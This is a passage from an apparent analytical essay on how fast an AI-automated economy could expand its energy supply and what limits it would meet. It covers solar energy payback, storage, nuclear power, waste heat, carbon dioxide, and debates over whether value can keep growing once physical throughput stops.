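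The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square meter, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. It would roll out over the ground like the sheeting farmers use against weeds, and steel staples would hold it down. The film uses perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that a layer half a thousandth of a millimeter thick is enough. Two such layers, each tuned to different colors, convert a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. At a sunny site, a square meter delivers about 40 watts averaged over day and night. Making a square meter of the panel alone takes about 4 million joules, which it generates in 28 hours.

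The rest of the system takes more energy than the panel does. Copper cables collect the current, and converters raise its voltage so that thin aluminum wires can carry the power long distances. Iron-air batteries store power for the night. They turn iron ore into iron as they charge and let the iron rust as they discharge. They return only about 55 percent of the electricity put into them, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries take about ten times as much material to store the same amount of energy.

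| Part of the system | Payback time with today's processes | Payback time at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and a 1,000 km power line | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Storage | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Total | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

The panel figure here is higher than 28 hours because the system needs extra panels to make up for losses in the batteries and wires. The total is 4.3 days if factories stand next to the panels and 28 days if the power travels 3,000 kilometers. On long lines, batteries save more energy than they require, because without them all the power has to travel during the day, which takes about 2.5 times as much aluminum.

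The last column shows the thermodynamic minimum energy for making the same materials. Aluminum smelters and the best iron plants already use only about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved the ratio. The design doesn't depend on better smelting, because its short payback time comes mainly from using so little material. Even if the materials took twice as much energy to make, the payback time would be three weeks.

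Rebuilding the whole system of short-lived panels every year would take about 3 percent of its energy output, compared with 4 percent for replacing ordinary panels that last 25 years and have an energy payback time of one year. But it would also mean collecting and recycling an enormous amount of plastic film every year.

### Counting the factories and the delays

The 10.4 days include the energy that goes into the materials but not the energy to build the smelters and factories. This construction energy hardly matters today because it is spread over decades of production. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, the average factory is only about three weeks old, so its construction energy is spread over very little output.

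The aluminum smelter shows how much this matters. It has to run for 16 days before the energy in the aluminum it has produced equals the energy that went into building it. Aluminum accounts for about 3 of the 10.4 days, so smelters add roughly 3 × 16 = 48 to the total cost of factories, measured in days squared. Binder did this for 36 processes and got a sum of 154. The faster the economy grows, the younger its factories are, so the effective payback time is 10.4 + 154g days, where g is the growth rate per day. The limit becomes

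g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 5.4 percent a day, which doubles the energy supply in 13 days. Factories raise the effective payback time from 10.4 days to almost 19.

Delays lower the growth rate g further. Energy spent d days before the system starts working counts e^(gd) times as much. The average delay for the power system is only about 2.4 days, because robots would do each step as soon as the materials were ready. Much of that delay would be spent waiting for sunrise. Factories take longer, usually two to three weeks. Aluminum smelters take up to five weeks, partly because their linings crack if they heat up too fast. With all these delays, the doubling time is 16 days.

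Binder varied the model's main assumptions. If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, the doubling time would be 32 days before counting delays. If transport added up to twelve days at every step, the doubling time would be about a month at most. The exact figure is uncertain, but within the model the doubling time is still a matter of weeks under these changes.

Solar capacity that started at one gigawatt and doubled every 16 days would match current human energy use, about 18,000 gigawatts, in less than eight months. This is an upper limit for one industry, not a forecast. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more than power does, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyze from basic physics.

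Several parts of the design also don't exist at scale. Perovskite cells with two layers have reached an efficiency of 28 percent in the laboratory, but nobody has deployed them across deserts, and the film would have to keep out moisture for a year. The battery needs a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of the 8,760 hours in a year. Claude estimated the size and construction time of many of the factories, and no engineer has built them in that form. If perovskite failed, the economy could fall back on silicon, but thin silicon cells take much more energy to make than a perovskite layer, so the energy payback time could be months instead of days.

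### The fastest growth on record

No large energy source has ever come near these limits. The table gives some of the fastest long expansions.

| Energy supply | Period | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American oil production | 1900–1929 | 10 percent | 7.4 years |
| Electricity in China | 2000–2010 | 12 percent | 6 years |
| Nuclear electricity, world | 1970–1985 | 22 percent | 3.5 years |
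| Solar electricity, world | 2010–2024 | 35 percent | 2.3 years |

The oil figure comes from *Hubbert's theory and photovoltaics* (2017), which reports that production rose 15-fold. Solar power has sustained the fastest growth for the longest time. It was growing by about 30 percent a year at the time of *Metals Production Requirements for Rapid Photovoltaics Deployment* (Kavlak and McNerney, 2015), and output in the first half of 2025 was still 31 percent higher than a year earlier. But the doubling time in Binder's design is about one-fiftieth of solar's.

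New energy sources also tend to grow fastest while they are small. Solar power grew from less than 0.2 percent of the world's electricity in 2010 to about 7 percent in 2024. Nuclear power had reached about 15 percent by 1985, but its output less than doubled over the next four decades, as costs rose and the Chernobyl accident turned many people against it. China's expansion is a better precedent for a whole economy, because it tripled a power system that was already large. World electricity use has grown by only about 3 percent a year since 2000.

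*A short review and discussion about the limiting factors* (Kratzenberg, Zürn and Rüther, 2021) lists ten obstacles that could slow the growth of wind and solar power from exponential to linear. Kratzenberg and his colleagues argued that if governments and companies dealt with these obstacles, exponential growth could eliminate nearly all carbon dioxide emissions from energy by 2030. Wind and solar supplied only about 15 percent of electricity in 2024, and a smaller share of total energy, so emissions will not fall that far by 2030.

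But with an energy payback time of 1.57 years, solar power could have grown by 89 percent a year, so energy payback was not what held it back. A solar farm takes much longer to recover its cost than to generate the energy used to build it, because its price includes wages, profits, land and permits all along the supply chain. If a farm costs $1,000 per kilowatt and each kilowatt generates 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year that sell for 4 cents each, the owner needs more than twelve years to recover the cost. Cheap compute workers would remove most of the wages. They would also increase demand for electricity. That demand grew slowly in rich countries during much of this period, which gave companies little reason to build faster.

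History is therefore a reasonable guide to how an expansion might begin, but not to how fast energy supply could eventually grow. Binder modeled how the American economy would change after AI became able to do all human work, using present production methods. In the model, electricity generation doubled in about four years, then doubled again in another two. The first doubling means growth of 19 percent a year, somewhat faster than China managed, and the second means 41 percent. Power supply grows slowly at first because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand, whereas robot production starts from almost nothing.

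To double its electricity supply in four years, the world would have to add an average of about 7,000 TWh a year, about six times the roughly 1,100 TWh it added in 2024. That would be a huge change, but much less extreme than doubling a power system every 16 days.

### Nights, cloudy weeks and winters

Solar panels produce no power at night and little in a northern winter. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of battery storage cannot make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. The later design stores enough energy for about half a day, which covers the night but not a week of bad weather.

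Beck estimated how much energy it takes to make the electricity supply reliable in Central Europe, for a system that gets 80 percent of its electricity from wind and 20 percent from the sun. The estimate is expressed as energy return, the electricity a system delivers over its life divided by the energy that goes into it.

| Backup | Energy return |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7 to 16.0 |
| Batteries for 1 hour | 7.1 to 12.5 |
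| Hydrogen stored between seasons | 3.4 to 7.7 |
| Natural gas by pipeline | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| Batteries for 24 hours | 0.7 to 2.3 |

A return below one means the system uses more energy than it delivers. Batteries do badly because they take a lot of energy to make and wear out quickly. The figure for gas counts the fuel burned, so it is less relevant to how fast an economy could build gas plants. Hydrogen is the most useful case for a growing solar economy. If such a system lasted 30 years and took all its energy at the start, a return of 3.4 to 7.7 would mean a payback time of roughly 4 to 9 years, which would limit growth to between 12 and 29 percent a year. The real limit would be somewhat higher, because some of the energy is used later to replace equipment. Still, Beck's figures suggest that an economy using today's technology in a cloudy region would struggle to grow explosively on wind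 and solar power.

A fast-growing economy could build most of its industry in deserts near the tropics, which have much milder winters and fewer clouds. Factories could also run only when the sun shines. Binder calculated that a version without batteries, with power lines and factories idle at night, would still double in 23 days at a distance of 1,000 kilometers.

Binder's batteries also take far less energy to make than the ones in use today. Each unit of storage capacity takes 3.8 units of energy to make, so storing one extra day of supply adds 3.8 days to the payback time. A full week of storage would raise the payback time from about 10 days to 35, before counting the additional factories. Growth would be much slower, but still far faster than today's. The storage objection is therefore strong against present technology, but much weaker against a desert system with iron-air batteries,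 if those batteries work as planned.

### Fossil fuels, fission and fusion

Fossil fuels would probably power the first years of a boom. Power plants and wells already exist, and in Binder's model their short payback times allow the whole economy to double in seven months. But oil would run short within a few doublings, and the carbon dioxide from coal and gas would become a serious problem sooner. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank, projects that new data centers will require 10 to 20 percent more American gas production. It argues that the country is technically able to build the wells, pipelines and power plants needed, and that the main obstacles are institutions and regulation. This seems right for an increase of that size, though orders for gas turbines already take years to fill.

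Fission needs no sunshine and very little land. Pearce doubted that it could grow fast enough to replace fossil fuels. Supplying nearly all the energy the world might need by 2050 would have required growth of 10.5 percent a year from 2010, while an energy payback time of ten years allows at most 10 percent. But that payback time comes from a study whose estimates for ordinary ore ranged from 1.5 to 92 years, depending partly on each country's energy mix. American fuel plants at the time also enriched uranium by a method that has since been replaced by centrifuges and used at least 24 times as much electricity. Binder finds that payback times for present-day energy sources are generally around one year, and that reactors could in principle have payback times of days or weeks, much like solar power.

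Construction time is the greater difficulty for fission. Suppose a reactor takes six years to build and a solar farm six months. Builders spend energy throughout construction, so the average delay between spending energy and the plant starting up is about half the construction time. With an energy payback time of one year, nuclear power could at best double in two years and solar power in ten months. Cutting the payback time to one month would reduce the doubling time only to about nine and a half months for nuclear, but to two months for solar. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) similarly concludes that either reinvestment or construction time can set a technology's fastest growth rate, and that shortening the other then helps little.

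Small factory-built reactors could shorten the wait for nuclear power. But the University of Sussex's *Nuclear vs renewable energy and the critical importance of independent research* (2020) found that nuclear projects had more delays, larger cost overruns and longer lead times than renewable projects of similar size. France is the best counterexample, having raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from about a quarter to three-quarters during the 1980s. Robots that worked around the clock might build faster still, but reactors would remain large and complicated, and safety checks take time even when labor is cheap.

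Fusion would also need large plants, and no commercial fusion plant exists. If it worked, it would end any fuel shortage, but Binder expects even longer construction delays than for fission. Fusion therefore seems more likely to matter once sunlight or land runs short than during the first decades of fast growth.

### Materials, chips and permits

Solar power needs some scarce materials. Kavlak and McNerney compared how fast metal production would have to grow to supply solar power with how fast it had grown in the past. Some types of panel would have required unusually fast growth, but silicon production could have grown within its historical range even if silicon panels supplied all the world's electricity by 2030. Silver production is harder to expand. *Hubbert's theory and photovoltaics* reports that the solar industry used about 75 million ounces of silver in both 2011 and 2016, although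 installations roughly tripled, and argues that manufacturers probably can't keep cutting the silver in each cell so quickly.

Binder's design replaces silver with more common metals but needs cesium and iodine for the perovskite. At 100,000 gigawatts, more than five times the world's present energy use, demand for both would exceed known reserves. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and engineers might find a perovskite that works without cesium. Copper would become a problem only after panels covered most of the Earth's land.

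Chips may be a more immediate obstacle. When another reader suggested they might be the main bottleneck, Binder replied that the economy could start more chip factories at once, but had not studied the question in detail. The reply addresses how fast an economy could grow after rearranging its industries, but is less convincing for the first few years, when only a few companies know how to make the machines.

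*The AI Industrial Explosion* treats current waits for turbines and transformers as queues that would shrink if manufacturers expanded. This is reasonable, since building a turbine takes much less time than waiting for one. It also assumes that advanced AI eliminates all regulatory delay, which is more questionable. Compute workers could write applications and environmental studies in minutes, but they could not make neighbors accept a power line or force a court to rule. Several of the largest estimates of possible growth depend on there being no regulatory delay. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

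A long wait for a permit slows growth less than a long construction time, because an application ties up almost no equipment. Developers who expected rapid growth could apply years ahead for everything they planned to build. A fixed annual limit on permits would slow growth much more. If governments approved new power plants equal to 10 percent of today's supply each year and never raised that amount, supply would take ten years to double and another twenty to double again, however quickly robots could build.

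## Waste heat and carbon dioxide

An economy has to get rid of the heat from the energy its power plants supply, however fast it can build them. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat. A truck's fuel ends up warming the engine, the brakes, the tires and the air. A few uses, such as smelting aluminum, store some energy for a while, but nearly all of it eventually becomes heat. Fans and cooling water can carry that heat out of a building, but the planet can lose it only by radiating it into space.

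### How a planet sheds heat

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm surface radiates:

P = σT⁴

P is in watts per square meter, and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Here σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, not the elasticity of substitution.

Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square meter, averaged over the whole globe and over day and night. It reflects 30 percent and absorbs about 238 watts, so it has to radiate 238 watts per square meter to keep a steady temperature. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface radiates that much at −18 °C. The ground averages about 15 °C because greenhouse gases absorb much of its radiation and send part of it back down.

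When people add heat, Earth warms until it radiates the extra heat to space. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. That is an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts), or roughly 0.04 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, compared with the 238 watts per square meter that Earth absorbs from sunlight.

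A hundredfold increase in energy use would bring waste heat to about 4 watts per square meter, close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. That would warm the Earth by about 1.2 °C directly, and by about 3 °C once the warming had added water vapor to the air and melted ice. An increase of that size takes about 230 years if energy use grows by 2 percent a year, 18 years if it grows by 30 percent a year, and less than seven years if it doubles every year.

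Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that energy use could grow a thousandfold. If the energy came from fission or fusion, waste heat would be a serious problem at a hundredfold increase.

### Why solar power adds less heat

Using coal, uranium or fusion fuel adds heat to the planet by releasing energy that would otherwise stay stored. A typical reactor releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, counting the heat from the electricity itself. Solar panels use sunlight that would reach the planet anyway. A panel turns some of that sunlight into electricity, which becomes heat somewhere else, so it adds to the planet's total heat only if it is darker than the ground it covers.

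Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, express this as

extra heat = P × (A − Aₛ) / (1 − Aₛ)

where P is the power the panels collect, A is the fraction of sunlight that the surface used to reflect, and Aₛ is the fraction that the panels reflect. Perfectly black panels on a surface that reflected 30 percent add heat equal to 30 percent of the power they collect.

This is a lower bound, because it assumes that panels convert all the light they absorb into useful power. Suppose instead that desert sand reflects 35 percent of sunlight, while a panel reflects 10 percent and converts 20 percent into electricity. Out of every 100 units of sunlight, the panel produces 20 units of electricity and adds 25 units of heat. That is 1.25 units of heat per unit of electricity, a little under half as much as a reactor adds. On darker ground that reflects 15 percent, the figure is 0.25.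 Solar farms therefore add more heat per unit of electricity in bright deserts, where it is easiest to find room for them, than on darker ground.

Waste heat from compute workers would not overheat the planet for a long time. A trillion of them with robot bodies, at 340 watts each, would add about 2 watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface if they ran on nuclear power and 0.8 if they ran on desert solar power. A hundred billion would add a tenth as much. Any machinery they operated would add more heat, and could easily use more energy than the workers.

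### How long until Earth is too hot

Balbi and Lingam ask how long a civilization could keep increasing its energy use before its planet became uninhabitable. They use two thresholds. According to ecological models they cite, warming of 6 °C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Warming of about 42 °C would cause a "moist greenhouse," in which a planet gradually loses its water. They find that if energy use grows by about 1 percent a year, a civilization reaches dangerous temperatures within roughly 1,000 years of industrializing.

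The table applies their formula to today's energy use, assuming that all the energy comes from fuels rather than sunlight.

| Waste heat per square meter | Multiple of today | Effect | Years at 2 percent growth | Years at 30 percent growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 watts | 100 | Similar to doubling carbon dioxide | 230 | 18 | 7 |
| 20 watts | 500 | 6 °C of direct warming | 315 | 24 | 9 |
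| 170 watts | 4,300 | 42 °C of direct warming | 420 | 32 | 12 |

The formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapor, so it probably understates the warming. Balbi and Lingam checked it against a climate simulation of heavily industrialized regions, where it gave 0.36 °C and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. If 4 watts per square meter eventually cause 3 °C of warming, about 8 are enough for 6 °C. At 30 percent annual growth, the economy would then reach the 6 °C threshold in 20 years instead of 24. At that growth rate, even a tenfold error in a threshold shifts the date by only nine years.

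In the best-known recent calculation of this kind, Murphy (2022, *Limits to economic growth*) found that if energy use kept growing by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold each century, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy meant this to show that such growth cannot continue, and expects energy use to peak long before heat becomes a problem.

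*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years, assuming that energy use grows by 15 percent a year. That is the recent growth rate of data centers' electricity demand, but the paper applies it to all the energy the world uses, of which data centers use less than 0.3 percent. If data centers' energy use alone grew at that rate, it would take about 39 years to match today's world total, so the boiling point would be more than a century away. The calculation also seems to start from −18 °C instead of the actual surface temperature, which would add about five years to the result.

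Replying to Murphy in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) point out that a runaway greenhouse, in which warming feeds on itself, would start well before temperatures reached the boiling point. That shortens Murphy's 400 years to about 300. But if population stopped growing while income per person and energy efficiency kept rising at recent rates, energy use would grow by only about 0.5 percent a year, and the limit would be more than 1,000 years away.

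They also built a growth model in which the limit arrives in less than 100 years or never, depending on how quickly research gets harder. The range is wide because the model keeps output growing at its historical rate and makes up for any shortfall in technology with extra energy. Energy's output elasticity in the model is 0.02, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points in annual technology growth means energy use has to grow 5 percentage points a year faster. A real economy would grow more slowly instead, so the dates at the short end are not credible forecasts.

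### Reflecting sunlight or leaving Earth

People could offset waste heat by reflecting more sunlight, with fine particles in the upper atmosphere or shades in space. Offsetting a hundredfold rise in energy use would mean blocking about 1.7 percent of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs, which might be feasible, though the side effects could be serious. A thousandfold rise would require blocking 17 percent, which would harm crops and reduce solar power. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would go from the first level of energy use to the second in nine years. Abbot and Malani note that blocking all sunlight would only slightly delay the boiling point. At 30 percent growth, the delay would be less than two years.

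Moving industry off Earth is a more lasting solution, because heat released in space doesn't warm the planet. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, recommend moving data centers there but warn that cooling is difficult in a vacuum, which has no air or water to carry heat away. Radiation can still remove enough heat. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a panel at 27 °C that radiates from both sides sheds about 900 watts per square meter, so a one-gigawatt data center needs roughly a square kilometer of radiators. Its solar panels would need about three times that area.

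### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu argue that heat, rather than data or money, will be the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades. They describe four paths. In the first, society does without AI, and waste heat grows with the economy until ecosystems collapse. In the other three, AI lets society save energy by organizing itself better. Society can then use the saved energy for more computing, leave some of it unused so that total heat falls, or expand until heat is just below the planet's limit. Zhu and Zhu favor using the saved energy for more computing, which holds total heat near its present level.

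The argument includes no figure for the planet's limit, so it can't show that the limit is decades rather than centuries away. The preferred cap also seems far too strict as a response to waste heat, which is currently only 0.04 watts per square meter. Describing solar power as thermally safe overlooks the extra heat absorbed when dark panels cover bright ground.

Zhu and Zhu's sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), assumes that the world is 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming and that the climate system takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules to warm by 1 °C. On these assumptions, another 1.42 × 10²³ joules would bring warming to 1.5 °C. Earth currently absorbs 2.19 × 10²² joules a year more than it radiates, so it would reach that point in 6.5 years. Zhu and Zhu predict that ecosystems will then collapse, and that uncontrolled growth in computing could bring the collapse forward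 to four or five years.

The arithmetic is right, but almost none of that imbalance is waste heat. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) puts all the heat people release at 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, one thirty-sixth of the imbalance. Greenhouse gases cause most of the rest. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main cause, but they treat the whole imbalance as human waste heat in their equation.

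AI contributes far less still, since the electricity that data centers used in 2025 equals about 0.008 percent of the imbalance. To shorten the countdown to five years, computing would have to release, on average, about 11 times as much heat as all the energy people use today. The predicted collapse is also doubtful, because there is no good evidence that ecosystems collapse worldwide at 1.5 °C. Governments chose that target because risks rise with temperature.

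### Carbon dioxide is the nearer limit

The greenhouse gases people have added to the atmosphere trap about 2.7 watts per square meter, according to research that Balbi and Lingam cite. That is almost 70 times the waste heat from all human energy use. The difference is large because heat soon escapes to space, while carbon dioxide stays in the air and keeps trapping more. *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing* calculates that the carbon dioxide from burning a fuel traps more heat within two months than the burning released, and more than 100,000 times as much over its whole time in the atmosphere.

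Fast growth narrows this gap, because most of the carbon dioxide would be new and have had little time to trap heat. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year with today's mix of fuels, the world would emit about 2 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide in ten years, as much as in 50 years at today's rate. If half of it stayed in the air, it would trap roughly another 1.4 watts per square meter, compared with about 0.5 watts of waste heat, so carbon dioxide would still cause trouble first.

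Unlike waste heat, carbon dioxide limits only certain fuels, so an economy can keep growing if it switches to others. The switch would be hardest at the beginning. In 2025 fossil fuels still supplied 86 percent of the world's energy, according to *Global energy demand continued to rise last year* (2026) from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland. If total energy use grew by 30 percent a year and fossil fuel use stayed flat, other sources would have to triple in the first year and nearly double in the second. These figures somewhat overstate the task, because burning fossil fuels wastes about two-thirds of their energy, and clean electricity would not have to replace the wasted energy.

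If an economy grew by 30 percent a year, its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output would have to fall by 23 percent a year to keep total emissions flat. Current progress is much slower. BOFIT reports that energy demand rose by 1.7 percent in 2025 and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.1 percent, so emissions per unit of energy fell by about 0.6 percent.

### What faster growth does to the climate

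*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) estimates how AI would affect the climate over this century. It extends Nordhaus's DICE model, in which output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. In the extended version, DICE-AI, investment in AI speeds up technological progress and automates more work. AI equipment causes more emissions per dollar than other equipment, but AI also helps the rest of the economy emit less and adapt to a warmer climate.

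The "ICT-like" scenario assumes that AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did. The "Industrial Revolution-like" scenario assumes a much larger effect. In the table, weak policy means a carbon price that started at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5 percent a year. The best policy is the carbon tax that maximizes welfare in the model.

| Result | No added AI growth | ICT-like | Industrial Revolution-like |
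|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person, 2100 | 1.8 percent | 2.1 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Emissions in 2100, weak policy | 62 billion tonnes | 76 billion tonnes | 111 billion tonnes |
| Peak warming this century, weak policy | 3.4 °C | 3.5 °C | 4.2 °C |
| Peak warming this century, best policy | 2.6 °C | 2.8 °C | 3.3 °C |
| Best carbon tax in 2100, per tonne | $356 | $291 | $557 |
| Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs, weak policy | — | 21 percent | 27 percent |
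| Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs, best policy | — | 4 percent | 1 percent |

AI increases emissions in both scenarios. In the faster one, it could avoid this only by cutting the whole economy's emissions per unit of output by about 90 percent at no extra cost, which Ye and colleagues consider unrealistic. The best climate policy keeps nearly all the economic gains from AI and, in the faster scenario, eliminates net emissions by 2100. Climate policy also raises investment in AI, because returns are higher in an economy less damaged by climate change.

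The losses depend heavily on how much damage warming does. Under weak policy, climate costs in the ICT-like scenario range from 5 percent of AI's gains with a mild estimate of damage to 106 percent with a severe one, in which case AI could leave people slightly worse off overall. The estimate of AI's own emissions is also rough because the model has no separate energy industry. It attaches emissions to each dollar of AI equipment, so it can't show what would happen if data centers switched quickly to solar or nuclear power.

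A bigger limitation here is that growth never exceeds about 4 percent a year. At that pace, the best policy can start gently and tighten over decades. In the faster scenario, the best carbon tax in 2025 is $36 a tonne, about half what it would be without added growth from AI, but by 2100 it is more than 50 percent higher than it would be without that growth. An economy growing by 30 percent a year could not wait decades to tighten its policy. Unless it built clean energy from the start, it would emit as much in the next ten years as the world would in 50 at today's rate.

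## Whether value can grow after physical use stops growing

Waste heat will eventually limit energy use on Earth, and the planet's land and metal are finite. Whether economic growth must stop too depends on how much value people can get from a fixed amount of energy and material. Economists call the flow of energy and materials through an economy its throughput. Decoupling means that output grows faster than throughput. It is relative if throughput still rises and absolute if throughput stays flat or falls. An economy that has reached its physical limits can grow only through absolute decoupling.

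### What real GDP counts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Real GDP leaves out changes that come only from rising prices. Statisticians in effect measure its growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each product, weighted by that product's share of spending. If energy makes up 5 percent of spending and its quantity stays the same while the quantity of everything else grows by 3 percent, real GDP grows by 2.85 percent.

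Statisticians measuring economic output try to count a better product as a larger quantity. If a new laptop costs the same as last year's model but buyers would pay 20 percent more for its features, it should count as 20 percent more output, even if it contains no more metal. New kinds of products add value too, although the statistics miss much of the gain because there is no earlier price to compare. A million people can also use a better computer program or surgical technique without a million times the materials.

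A dollar of real GDP doesn't correspond to any fixed number of joules or kilograms. The definition of real GDP allows it to grow forever while energy and material use stays flat. Any limit has to come from what people value and from the least energy and material needed to provide it.

### Murphy's argument

Murphy, the physicist who calculated when waste heat would boil the oceans, argues that physical limits must eventually end economic growth too. He starts with energy use, which cannot keep rising. If it grew 2.3 percent a year, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth in a little over 400 years, and the Sun's entire output about 900 years after that.

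Efficiency gains can make up for flat energy use only for a while. The energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1.1 percent a year, but many machines have little room left to improve. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Heating a liter of water by one degree will always take 4,184 joules. Murphy expects efficiency to improve by much less than a factor of ten in most uses.

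Once physical use stops growing, economic growth would have to come from things that need hardly any extra energy or material, such as counseling or fine art. Suppose half of the economy depends on physical resources at that point, and total output keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year. The physical share would fall to 5 percent after a century and to 0.5 percent after two, by which time food, energy and materials would be almost free.

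In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (Do the Math blog, 2012), an account of a dinner conversation with an economist, Murphy argues that essentials such as energy cannot become arbitrarily cheap. If energy did, one person could buy all of it and bring the economy to a halt. Others would bid the price back up, so energy's share of spending must have a floor. Murphy concludes that real growth stops once the share reaches that floor.

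How much growth this allows depends on how small a share of the economy energy and other physical resources can become. At dinner, Murphy put energy's share at about 10 percent of GDP, and the economist suggested it could fall no lower than 1 percent. Output could then rise tenfold without any increase in energy supply, which would take a century at 2.3 percent a year but nine years at 30 percent. In another of Murphy's scenarios, activities that need few resources never exceed 75 percent of the economy, and output grows only twofold after physical growth ends.

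### Why a floor on energy's share does not stop growth

The economist Noah Smith, on Noahpinion, replied that air is finite and essential, yet it costs nothing and nobody tries to corner the market. Anyone who tried would drive up the price while buying and would probably lose money when selling. Smith is right about cornering, but air is a poor comparison for energy. There is far more air than people can breathe, while a growing economy might want much more energy than the limit allowed. Food is a closer match because it is essential and takes effort to produce, yet farming is only a small part of world output.

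Hanson has a more basic objection. In *Murphy on Growth Limits*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that growth can continue even if energy's share never falls. He uses the formula

U = E^a × N^(1−a)

where U is the value people get, E is energy, N is everything else and a is energy's share of spending. This is the earlier growth formula with energy in place of land, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) is one. Let energy's share be 1 percent and suppose that N doubles while E stays fixed. The price of energy doubles relative to other things, and its share stays at 1 percent. Murphy would call this inflation without growth. But people have twice as much of everything else and the same amount of energy, and U has risen by 99 percent.

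If σ is below one and nobody finds ways to get more from each unit of energy, energy's share rises toward 100 percent and growth stops. Energy then caps output, as land did in the earlier examples. Murphy could therefore be right that growth must end, but it doesn't follow from the fact that energy's share can't fall below some minimum.

Murphy also argued that some people would always prefer real flowers to virtual ones, so energy use per person could not fall close to zero. Smith and Hanson both answered that growth does not have to reach everyone. If incomes kept growing at a steady percentage rate for only half the population, average income would eventually grow at that rate too.

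Hanson's formula doesn't specify what N, or "everything else", consists of. If N is machines and compute workers, it cannot double while energy use stays flat, because they run on energy. If energy and material use are both fixed, N can grow only if people find more valuable ways to use them. Murphy concedes that life could keep improving in this way, perhaps for thousands of years, but doubts that it could improve by 2 percent a year. Hanson also expects growth to end, because he thinks better designs will become steadily harder to find.

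### How much value could one atom support?

Hanson argued for such a limit in *Limits To Growth*, also on Overcoming Bias (2009). The world economy doubles about every 15 years. If that continued for 10,000 years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200. Our galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms, and even light could not reach much beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Vinding's *The future of growth* (2020) presents this calculation alongside limits on computation and energy that lead to similar conclusions.

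The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter," so a shortage of atoms need not limit people's standard of living if they enjoy virtual goods as much as real ones. In *Robin's Atoms*, on the blog Bet On It, he imagines a universe whose one inhabitant has a perfect virtual reality machine that can simulate anything that person thinks of. He asks why we shouldn't call that person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours.

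Hanson tests whether value can keep growing without more physical resources by asking what a person would give up for that growth. Suppose someone at subsistence level, whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income, can choose either today's average income, about 20 times subsistence, or a roll of 69 ten-sided dice that pays 10^140 times subsistence if every die comes up one. This person should choose the dice. Hanson doubts that any experience could be good enough to make a human want that bet.

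The result depends heavily on the square root. Economists often assume instead that each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction. Moving from subsistence to 10^140 times subsistence would then be worth about 108 times as much as moving to today's average income, so the person would want odds better than 1 in 108. A life that good would be extraordinary but isn't obviously impossible, so Hanson's dice give weaker evidence of a limit under this assumption than under the square root.

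Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* (2021), illustrates the limit with an imaginary year. Every second of it is as good as the best second of your life, and each second is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. An economy growing by 2 percent a year would take about 9,000 years to match the value of one person having such a year for every atom in the galaxy. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those years would have to be 20 billion times better still.

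Karnofsky doesn't claim to prove this. He thinks a civilization able to create so much value would probably find the best ways to arrange matter and approach the limit quickly, instead of improving by 2 percent a year for thousands of years. He also assumes that growth means a real increase in everything people value about the economy. Measured GDP could behave differently, because it combines many small yearly comparisons without directly comparing the first year with the last.

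These arguments make unending exponential growth very hard to believe. At 30 percent a year, the economy would take about 500 years to reach the size of one present-day world economy for every atom in the solar system. But the arguments don't rule out enormous growth before growth ends, including a thousandfold rise in value per atom.

### Can even a constant throughput last?

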